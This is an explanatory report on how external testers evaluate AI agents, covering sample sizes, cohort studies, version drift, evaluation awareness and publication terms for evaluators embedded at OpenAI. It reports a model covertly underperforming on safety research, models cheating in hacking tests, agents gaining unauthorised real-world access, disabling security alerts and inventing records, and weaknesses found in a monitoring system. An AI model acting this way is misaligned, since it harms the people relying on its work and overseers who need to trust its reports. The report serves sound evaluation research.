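A ceiling effect is the opposite problem, and one test can have both. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December 2026, gives results for three models. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The third model, Sol, failed every time.

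The test clearly separates both Astra models from Sol. Success rates can't separate the Astra models from each other, because 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate as low as 78 per cent. The rates also don't show how close Sol came to succeeding.

Time and cost were more informative. A median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Evaluators can often still compare models by recording something finer than pass or fail, such as the number of steps an agent completed, but they have to use the same measure for each model. The "five hours" in Engadget's headline was the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, and the fastest time can only fall or stay the same as evaluators add runs.

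A configuration error also gave the agents more network access than UK AISI intended. If all three models had the same advantage, the error weakens the comparison between them less than it weakens the claim that an agent could break in from outside.

An evaluator can first try a new set of tasks on an older model, and change the difficulty if the model always fails or always succeeds. Checking for a floor or ceiling in this way can take a day, though building a harder test takes months.

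### How many runs a comparison takes

A comparison usually takes more runs than a single estimate of similar precision, because both rates are uncertain. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of runs in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the true failure rates. The value 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the rates are equal. The value 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 runs per group.

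| True failure rates | Runs needed in each group, roughly |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 30 |
| 6.3% and 29.2% (the rates for Sol and Astra) | 40 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

With 30 runs per group, an evaluator can reliably distinguish a 10 per cent failure rate only from a rate of about 40 per cent or more. If a safeguard halved the rate from 10 to 5 per cent, a test of that size would miss the improvement about nine times in ten. Exact methods for small samples need nearly 40 runs per group to distinguish 10 from 40 per cent.

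Giving both agents the same scenarios can reduce the number of runs needed. Some scenarios cause almost any agent to fail, and comparing results scenario by scenario removes that shared variation. If the two agents' outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing a 10 per cent failure rate from a 5 per cent one takes about 225 scenarios, with one run by each agent, instead of 430 runs per agent.

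Evaluators can also avoid doing more runs on questions they have already settled. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that adds runs where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

Even several hundred runs can be too few to tell rival models apart. UK AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules, and The Decoder reports that all five cheated in some runs. The rates were 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview.

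If every model had about 475 runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real. Sol and GPT-5.5 can't be ranked, because telling 12.6 per cent from 11.4 would take about 11,500 runs of each. Comparing five models means testing ten pairs. If all five were equally prone to cheating and the evaluator used the usual 5 per cent significance cut-off for each pair, at least one false difference would appear more than a quarter of the time. The ranking probably matters less to a customer than the fact that switching between these models wouldn't avoid the problem.

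### Following a population of agents

Epidemiologists study smoking by following a defined group, called a cohort, and recording who smokes and who later develops a disease, because they can't order people to smoke for 20 years. In November 2026 Jiang and Colditz, who work in public health at Washington University in St. Louis, proposed studying agents the same way.

The safety study enrolled 200 agents built on nine models from five developers, chosen roughly according to each developer's estimated share of use. Every agent started with an empty history and worked through the same 18 data-analysis tasks in the same order. Each had a shell, a tool for running code, and a notebook that kept its notes from one task to the next.

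The instructions named the files needed for each task and said that the other files in the folder were not part of it. They neither told the agent to open those other files nor forbade it. Jiang and Colditz called opening an unneeded file "curiosity" and treated it as the exposure, the equivalent of smoking. The outcome was "probing", or going beyond the task folder, for instance by searching the system or trying something that the environment blocked. Fixed rules were used to score every command in the logs, and a human reviewer agreed with the scores on all 50 tasks in a random sample.

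The agents probed in 641 of 3,600 tasks, or 18 per cent. After adjusting for the model, the task and how far into the task the agent was, Jiang and Colditz found that the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high if the agent had already been curious in that task as if it had not (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 15 per cent chance of probing would become about 26 per cent. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would prevent about a quarter of the probing (interval 5 to 38 per cent).

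Curiosity also fell without any intervention, from 32 per cent of the first six tasks to 19 per cent of the other twelve, while probing hardly changed. An evaluator who told the agents after the sixth task to leave extra files alone, and then compared their behaviour before and after without a control group, would have wrongly attributed the decline to the instruction.

Only 72 of the 200 agents ever probed. If every agent had had an 18 per cent chance of probing in each task, about 3 per cent would have finished all 18 tasks without probing, but 64 per cent did. A tester who worked with one randomly chosen agent would therefore probably have seen no probing, however many of the 18 tasks they watched.

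The second cohort was used to study accuracy and had 106 agents on the same nine models, each with 20 tasks. Agents gave a wrong or missing answer in 30 per cent of tasks. The analysis also measured how often each agent checked the data before deciding how to analyse them. Agents that had checked more often on earlier tasks did somewhat better on the next one (odds ratio 0.82, 0.67 to 0.98, per standard deviation of extra checking). When two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19 per cent of pairs, so comparing two models through one agent each is risky.

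Neither study shows cause and effect. Something in an agent's earlier work might make it both curious and inclined to probe, and the lower end of the interval for curiosity is close to 1, the value that would mean no association. Jiang and Colditz defend observation because an agent instructed to be curious shows obedience, not curiosity. That is fair, but researchers can experiment on agents in ways they can't on smokers. They could leave the unneeded files out of the folder for a random half of the agents and see whether probing falls. The cohort design seems more valuable for agents already at work in companies, where outside researchers don't control the tasks. Jiang and Colditz say that their findings show what the design can estimate, not how deployed agents behave.

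The studies report no cost figures. Running the two cohorts' combined 5,720 tasks may well be feasible within two weeks of computing, but writing the tasks, scoring rules and protocols could easily take longer.

### People as the baseline

Human assistants also fall for impostors and send private files to the wrong person. An agent that makes these mistakes in 5 per cent of attempts could be better or worse than the staff it would replace, and only a test on people can show which.

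*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what readers need to know about such a comparison: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, the conditions of the human test, and any important differences from the AI's test.

Those differences can decide the result. People who know they are in a security study are likely to be more suspicious than on an ordinary working day. They also remember earlier attempts to trick them, whereas an evaluator can restart an agent from the same state after every attempt. Testing people without warning would be more realistic, but deceiving them raises ethical questions that take time to resolve.

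Two weeks is rarely enough to build a fair comparison from scratch. If a task takes an hour, 430 attempts would occupy six people full-time for almost two weeks, not counting recruitment and training. Six people would also be a very small sample of people in general. Even METR's established task suite lacked human completion times for most of its longest tasks.

This is a strong objection to demanding a new human baseline in every short test, but a weaker one to using human baselines at all. Human performance on a fixed task probably changes much more slowly than AI performance. Evaluators can therefore measure it once and compare several generations of agents with it, as long as they keep the conditions the same and the tasks out of the models' training data.

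The standard also allows tests without a human comparison, but the developer should then explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. In a two-week test, the previous model is usually the realistic choice, although comparing the agent with it can't support a claim that the agent is safer than a person.

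Testing a handful of people can still help evaluators check the test itself. If five competent human assistants all fall for the same impersonation, the scenario may contain no usable sign that the message is false, and an agent's failure in it is much weaker evidence of a problem with the agent.

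## Does the agent that was tested behave like the one people use?

Even a well-designed test with many runs shows only how the agent behaved during testing. Customers may see different behaviour, because developers keep changing an agent after the test and some failures take longer than two weeks to appear. The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and users may make heavier or different demands on it than the testers did.

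### The version gap

An agent consists of a model and its system prompt, tools, settings and safety filters, and a change to any of them can change how the agent behaves. Some changes happen during the test. METR received two checkpoints of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within four days, and *Agents of Chaos* upgraded OpenClaw partway through its two weeks of testing.

Developers also change models in response to tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's system card for the two models. OpenAI found that both had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. This was a good use of a test result, but anyone who had measured jailbreak resistance before the adjustment would have a failure rate for a version that customers can't use.

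The changes continue after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it and its users' behaviour change. They want evaluators to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when any condition is no longer met. An evaluator testing an email agent could write, for example, that the findings apply to one checkpoint with three named tools. If the developer then gave the agent a shell, customers would know that the report no longer covered it. Writing down these conditions takes an evaluator almost no effort, but someone has to keep watching for changes after the two weeks end.

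Checking that the tested and the released agent are the same is harder than it sounds.

| What may differ | A possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights (the numbers that training produces) | Compare hashes, short codes that change if the file changes | Whether the company's servers run that file |
| System prompt, tools and settings | Compare dated copies of the configuration | Changes for some customers only |
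| Safety filters | Send the same borderline requests before and after release | Filters that depend on a user's history |
| Behaviour as a whole | Repeat part of the test on the released version | Small changes |

An outsider who uses an API can't calculate a hash of the model's weights, so the company has to do it or give someone else access to its systems. Even identical weights can give slightly different answers if the company runs them at lower numerical precision to save money. Proving which weights a server is running would take hardware checks, which Brundage and colleagues include only at their highest assurance level.

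The most practical check for an outsider is to repeat part of the test. A clear difference in behaviour shows that something has changed, but similar results don't rule out a change. A few dozen runs of each version would reveal only a large change. Comparing the two versions' next-word probabilities would reveal much smaller changes, if the developer provided them.

The final version may also be the wrong one to test. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This is part of Marius Hobbhahn's case for testing during training. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it plans to become an embedded evaluator.

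### Slow failures and rare failures

More runs can reveal a rare failure, but a failure that develops slowly appears only when the agent has a history, such as a memory full of outdated notes or a project that has gone on for months. Running a thousand new agents side by side for two weeks won't reveal it.

Testers can try to supply the history. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and having different models continue from the same point. For agents, a separate language model imitates the tools' replies, using a snapshot of the code and a record of earlier tool calls. An external evaluator could start an agent with three months of somebody's emails and notes. This would be much better than an empty mailbox, although the agent might have kept different notes if it had done the work itself.

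*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes an alternative to very large tests for rare failures. It uses each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. The researchers found that the largest probability in a sample grows predictably as the sample gets bigger, so they could extrapolate to samples they hadn't tested.

As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 queries once in 100,000. If the probability keeps rising tenfold with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of a million queries will produce the behaviour once in 100 attempts. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have missed the behaviour, yet the company should expect it soon after release.

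The paper's forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested, and for behaviours as different as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power. But to use the method, an evaluator needs a way to measure tiny probabilities, and repeated sampling is far too slow to measure a probability of one in a million. The forecast also depends on future queries resembling the tested ones. It doesn't help with failures that develop slowly, because it extrapolates to more queries, not to a longer history.

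Some failures are noticed only when people give the agent real work. According to an OpenAI report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety and alignment tasks. It added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

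Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could test for it by giving Astra matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden grading criteria on the safety tasks and about 16 per cent on the capabilities tasks. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, didn't have this problem, so comparing the two models would also have revealed it.

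Marcus Williams, whose comments thezvi also quotes, sees no evidence that Astra was pursuing a strategy. He thinks it may have found the tasks questionable without wanting to refuse them openly. Whatever the cause, an outside evaluator could probably have run the same comparison within two weeks. The hard part was thinking of it, which the researchers did because they had worked with the agent every day.

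### When an agent recognises the test

Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing, at least in OpenAI's models. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi describes the earlier model as already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in its output. He concludes that later Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but one comparison between two releases is weak evidence for that prediction.

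Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) measured much less evaluation awareness with a different method. In *Audit tools of the trade*, a panel of AI models rated transcripts of coding agents for signs of it, and most ratings were at the bottom of the scale. The study tested Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, not OpenAI's models. The raters could also judge only what appeared in the transcript, so an agent that recognised a test without saying so would get a low rating. There is therefore no single figure for how aware today's agents are of being tested.

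In one study, OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This somewhat surprised OpenAI, and it contradicts the common assumption that an agent behaves better when it knows it is being tested. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model might try to get around a warning if it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them even though it overstated how often they would fail in real use.

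An agent that mistakenly believes it is in a test can be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. An agent that is used to simulated targets may attack a real one because it assumes nobody will get hurt.

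Evaluators can calculate how much an agent's awareness of being tested could weaken a clean result. Suppose that an agent completes 300 runs without a failure and recognises the test in 240 of them. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 60 runs are informative, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from 1% to about 5%. If it recognised the test in every run, there would be no useful bound. This is the worst case, because many agents that recognise a test may behave as they normally would. In practice, evaluators may also be unable to tell in which runs the agent recognised the test.

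More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they take time to build. Apollo Research did not formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it lacked the time to develop experiments. Realistic tests may also become outdated. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

An agent can also do well in a test without recognising that it is being tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has taught its models to game the standard alignment tests. A model that has practised on similar tasks may have learned the right answers to those tasks and little else. Testers can guard against this better with new tasks that the developer has never seen than with more realistic versions of familiar ones.

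### How hard the testers tried

Slater and colleagues tested how much an evaluation's results depend on what is available to the testers. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the user and the tools. A second model, the target, acts as the agent, and other models score its behaviour from 1 to 10. Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each tested both targets 20 times under most conditions.

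The clearest results were for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. When Grok was the auditor, giving it a real codebase as inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in the other. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, scores were near the bottom of the scale with or without the codebase.

By contrast, letting the auditors read transcripts of the target's attempts at a related benchmark raised reward-hacking scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving them only the benchmark's abstract, a short summary of what it measures, produced most of the same rise, so the transcripts themselves apparently added little. Under a different framing of the same behaviour, the transcripts didn't raise the scores.

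An evaluator using GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor would have reported almost no reward hacking without extra material, and considerably more after pasting one paragraph into the instructions, even when testing the same agents in the same week. Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful instructions, the other two behaviours they studied. For compliance with harmful instructions, they had to drop the results with GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor because its safety system blocked the work unless the auditor had a codebase.

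It isn't clear which of the scores is closest to the truth. The codebase made the scenarios with Grok as auditor seem more realistic to raters, and OpenAI's finding about warnings also suggests that agents may behave better when a situation seems real. If that explains the lower score, the lower score is more accurate. Another possible explanation, from Slater and colleagues, is that a fixed codebase limits the auditor's freedom to invent a tempting scenario, which would make the lower score the result of a weaker test. An evaluator who wants to know how bad an agent's behaviour can get should rely on the higher scores, but those scores don't show how often customers will see that behaviour.

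Human testers depend on time and instructions too. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's Astra model before its release. It reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. Someone with bad intentions has no such deadline after release. If a test is too short to try several prompts, tools and scenarios, the testers should report which ones they tried, because a clean result applies only to those.

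GPT-6 Astra performed poorly on safety research. External evaluators are often safety researchers, so their tasks may look like safety research to the agent. If framing a task as safety research can by itself lower an agent's score by more than a third, a test of dangerous capabilities could underestimate them. Evaluators can easily check for this by describing some of the tasks differently.

### Starting from the company's own record

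Companies have far more evidence about how their agents behave in real work than an outsider could produce in two weeks, so an outside team could start with the company's record of misbehaviour and then test whether that record understates the risk. In July 2026, METR published a post on how independent researchers could investigate agents' tendencies after an incident, including the questions they should answer and the access they might need.

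The LessWrong post *model ethology for understanding average case alignment* proposes a similar plan. Researchers would collect examples of misbehaviour from real or realistic use, then change the environment or the model and see when the behaviour recurs. For example, in one case OpenAI published, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent treated the instruction as covering security alerts and disabled them. Researchers could repeat the task with differently worded instructions and count how often the agent disables the alerts. Two weeks is enough for that because the published case already provides the scenario.

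The record will be incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors can miss misbehaviour and that when a safeguard blocks an action, the record doesn't show what the agent would have done next. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's staff also use agents for different work than its customers do.

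Searching old transcripts is also error-prone. Anthropic first used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth in August 2026, while preparing transcripts for METR, in a set that the search had missed. That incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and it went unnoticed until about six months after the model's release.

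Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence about that kind of incident, but the search can't reveal misbehaviour that involves no internet access, and Claude may have blind spots when it reviews the work of other Claude models.

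Evaluators could estimate how many incidents they have missed the way ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed. Suppose a monitor finds 40 incidents in a month of logs and human reviewers working separately find 30, with 20 on both lists. The monitor caught two thirds of the incidents the reviewers found. If it also caught two thirds of all incidents, there were about 60, ten more than the 50 on the combined lists. The estimate will be too low if the monitor and the reviewers tend to miss the same incidents, which is likely when an agent hides what it did.

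This kind of work needs deeper access than a normal pre-release test, and some evaluators are beginning to get it. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report) says that the six have company laptops and can use many of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers their access weaker than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

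Apollo's team of six at OpenAI will examine whether models have tried to subvert the company's safeguards during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The harder that reasoning is to detect, the weaker the evidence from finding no attempts.

### Artificial tests still catch some failures

Artificial tests can still be useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about behaviour in other settings from a test, but he also thinks the findings can be very meaningful. He believes there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal beyond the task.

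Tests are most useful for failures that are frequent and easy to see. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects in more than a quarter of runs, even though it may have detected that the projects were simulated. The rate may differ in real use, but the result still tells the developer that something needs fixing. A few dozen runs are enough to spot a failure this frequent, and they fit easily into two weeks.

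A test can miss even a large failure. Astra's underperformance on safety research was also large, and it went unnoticed until OpenAI's staff ran into it. To catch a failure, testers need to suspect it in advance or give the agent enough varied work for it to show up. OpenAI now uses AI agents with large computing budgets to search for unexpected failures. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data.

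Evaluators can also measure what their tests would miss. One method Redwood Research describes for showing that an alignment test would catch a misaligned model works like Kaur's positive control, except that the developer trains a similar model to misbehave. The developer could give an external evaluator both this model and the real one without saying which is which. The planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so finding it is weaker evidence about the test than missing it would be.

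The other way is to check whether the real model can fool the test. Testers could instruct it to misbehave without getting caught. If it fails, it probably couldn't have fooled them earlier either, though a model that is good at hiding its abilities could fail on purpose.

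## Can anyone check the result when the materials are withheld?

Evaluators rarely publish everything they used, often because the company whose agent they tested won't let them. Whether outsiders can still check the result depends on what they want to know: whether the evaluators counted correctly, whether the same test would give the same result again, or whether the conclusion holds beyond that test. Each question requires a different check and different materials.

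### Re-analysing, re-running and replicating

Re-analysis means working through the same records again. The checker needs the transcripts, the scores and the scoring rules, but no access to the agent. When METR counted 14 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as cheating, for example, anyone with the transcripts could have disputed individual cases and recalculated the time horizon. The checker can't detect runs missing from the records.

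To re-run a test on the same agent, a checker needs the prompts, code, tools, settings and exact model version. A re-run helps show whether the first result was due to chance, but it repeats any flaw in the design. For example, if a scenario gives the agent no way to tell that a message is false, the agent will probably treat it as true again.

The exact model version tested is often hard to get. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as final release candidates. Customers cannusually get early checkpoints. METR also tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI supplied, so nobody could repeat that test without OpenAI's help.

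To replicate a result, a new team writes its own tests of the same claim. The team needs access to the agent and a precise statement of the claim, but very little from the original evaluators. If both teams get the same result, a bug in the first test is unlikely to explain it. The reason for a disagreement may be hard to identify, because the new tests may be easier or the agent may have changed.

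Outsiders therefore cannot re-run an evaluation if its prompts are secret, but they may still be able to replicate it. If only the company can use the model, they can do neither, though they could still re-analyse any published transcripts.

*Agents of Chaos* is fairly open by this measure. The dates in its linked logs raise doubts about which Claude model was used in two of the cases, and a summary would have hidden that problem. But readers can't check everything from the published conversations, because some of the evidence was elsewhere, such as the email that Ash wrongly said was gone.

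Nobody could closely re-run the study, because the volunteers improvised and the agents' memories formed over two weeks of contact with them. It would be much easier to replicate the study with new agents and new people attacking them, since OpenClaw is open source and another team could set up its own agents.

### Why the same test can give a different result

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word. But outputs vary even at temperature zero, according to *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One cause is batching, in which the provider processes many customers' requests together. The grouping can slightly alter how the computer rounds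 its calculations, which is enough to change the choice between two almost equally probable words.

Small differences matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's earlier actions affect its later steps. If each step in a 200-step run had a 1 per cent chance of coming out differently the second time, only about 13 per cent of re-runs would follow the original path to the end.

The provider may also have changed something, such as how much text the model can handle, without renaming the model. If another language model scores the transcripts, its judgements may vary too.

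The test environment also changes over time. Websites change, software packages get updates, and people remember what happened last time. In UK AISI's July incident, later agents used what an earlier one had left online, so even the test's own runs did not all start from the same conditions.

Evaluators should therefore compare failure rates, not individual transcripts. If an agent's true failure rate is 20 per cent, 50 runs will usually produce between 5 and 16 failures. A second team that sees 6 failures where the first saw 14 hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

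### Good reasons to withhold, and their limits

Evaluators and companies have four serious reasons to keep materials private, and each covers only some of the materials.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What evaluators can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous content | Dangerous questions and answers, working attacks, jailbreaks | Numbers of runs and failures, scoring rules, harmless sample tasks |
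| Leakage into training | Questions, answers and the transcripts that contain them, while the test is in use | Results, retired questions, a description of what the test covers |
| Trade secrets | Model weights, training data, source code, plans for products | Failure rates, the evaluators' own methods |
| Privacy | Names, messages and other details of real people | Transcripts about invented people, or with identifying details removed |

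The Canadian AI safety institute makes a similar distinction in a post that UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, while allowing evaluators to withhold details such as hazardous datasets and jailbreaks.

The strongest reason to withhold materials is that they contain hazardous content. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous, but details of a security flaw become much less useful to attackers once everyone affected has repaired it, so evaluators can often publish those details later.

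Leakage is a problem because a model that has trained on the test questions may score well without having the ability the test measures. That risk justifies keeping the questions secret only while someone still intends to use them, and it doesn't justify withholding them from a second evaluator who agrees to keep them private.

The evaluator may also need to hide the questions from the developer. That is difficult over an API, because every prompt passes through the developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems* (2025) argues that both sides have legitimate secrets, and explores cryptographic and hardware ways to protect them. For example, protected hardware could run a private test on a private model and release only the score. But a broken task would go unnoticed if nobody could read the transcripts.

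Trade secrets are the hardest reason for withholding materials to assess, because usually only the company knows what a competitor could learn from a given detail. Companies also worry that evaluators working on their premises could take information to rivals. That concern justifies confidentiality agreements and limits on whom evaluators may work for next, but not keeping a failure rate from the public.

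The privacy risk of publishing transcripts depends on where the data came from. Jarvis's mailbox in *Agents of Chaos* contained an invented social security number, so publishing the leak hurt nobody. In transcripts of real use, a person may be recognisable from their job and travel plans even after their name has been removed. A second evaluator could still read such transcripts in a secure room.

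None of these reasons covers a result that is merely embarrassing.

### METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI

The public received very little from the review of OpenAI's monitoring system that METR and Redwood Research carried out from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the two researchers, one from each organisation, could use OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some of its technical staff, but they had to work on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

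OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses the evaluators found. The evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary.

Keeping the weaknesses themselves secret was reasonable, at least until OpenAI had repaired them. The terms also prevented the evaluators from independently disclosing the redactions, which they could do in some previous evaluations, and this is harder to defend. As a result, readers can't tell whether the summary is missing something important. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

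OpenAI told the evaluators that it had repaired every weakness affecting its deployed safeguards, but they had not verified this. They would have needed to retry the original attacks after the repairs and test new variations. A third party would have even more trouble, because the review covered the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise. Repeating the original review would require a saved copy of the old system.

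### The November 2026 agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on what each assessment needs, the evaluators may get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk with staff, according to the announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The publication terms differ by evaluator.

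Apollo Research plans two public reports on whether models try to subvert OpenAI's safeguards, and the reports will include the questions it couldn't assess. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, called "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the pilot.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo, quoted by thezvi, says it is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot, since Apollo can at least say that something is missing and why it matters.

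Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning that the company officially vouches for it, or if Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could report this if OpenAI attested to it or if the system's logs showed the gap. If OpenAI declined and there were no logs, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

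The rule has some merit, because an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. An attestation also makes the company answerable for the statement. But it is still a developer's assurance, not independent evidence, even when Apollo publishes it. The rule also gives OpenAI the most control over claims that only its staff can support, such as what managers knew and when. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, how much readers learn from the refusal will depend on how specifically Apollo can describe the claim.

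Other restrictions apply before Apollo has anything to publish. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, and follow-up questions about confidential information must go through OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the company can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. A redaction statement might not cover evidence that the evaluators never saw or never knew to ask for.

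Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also report which extra access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. This could partly address the problem of evidence the evaluators never saw, because readers will know what else Transluce tried to examine.

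Transluce can't publish any results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although it will have access to at least one. If that model behaved much worse than the released ones, the public report would have to leave this out. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so somebody outside OpenAI's management can act on them. Readers will at least know about this gap in advance, and the lack of published results about internal models isn't evidence that those models behaved well.

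METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, though OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish findings as the work progresses.

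*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to act on findings before evaluators publish them, one of seven principles it set out in September. Delay makes more sense for a flaw that attackers could use than for a failure rate that customers need when deciding whether to buy the agent.

The table compares what an outsider without special access could check in five cases. For the two OpenAI pilots that had not yet reported in November, it shows what the announced terms would allow.

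| Case | Re-analyse the records | Re-run the test | Replicate with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agents of Chaos* | Partly, from the published conversations | Only loosely | Yes |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Not the companies' private information | Only on public models, with METR's tasks | Only on public models |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | No | No | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Only what OpenAI doesn't redact | Only on released models, if the tests become public | Only on released models |
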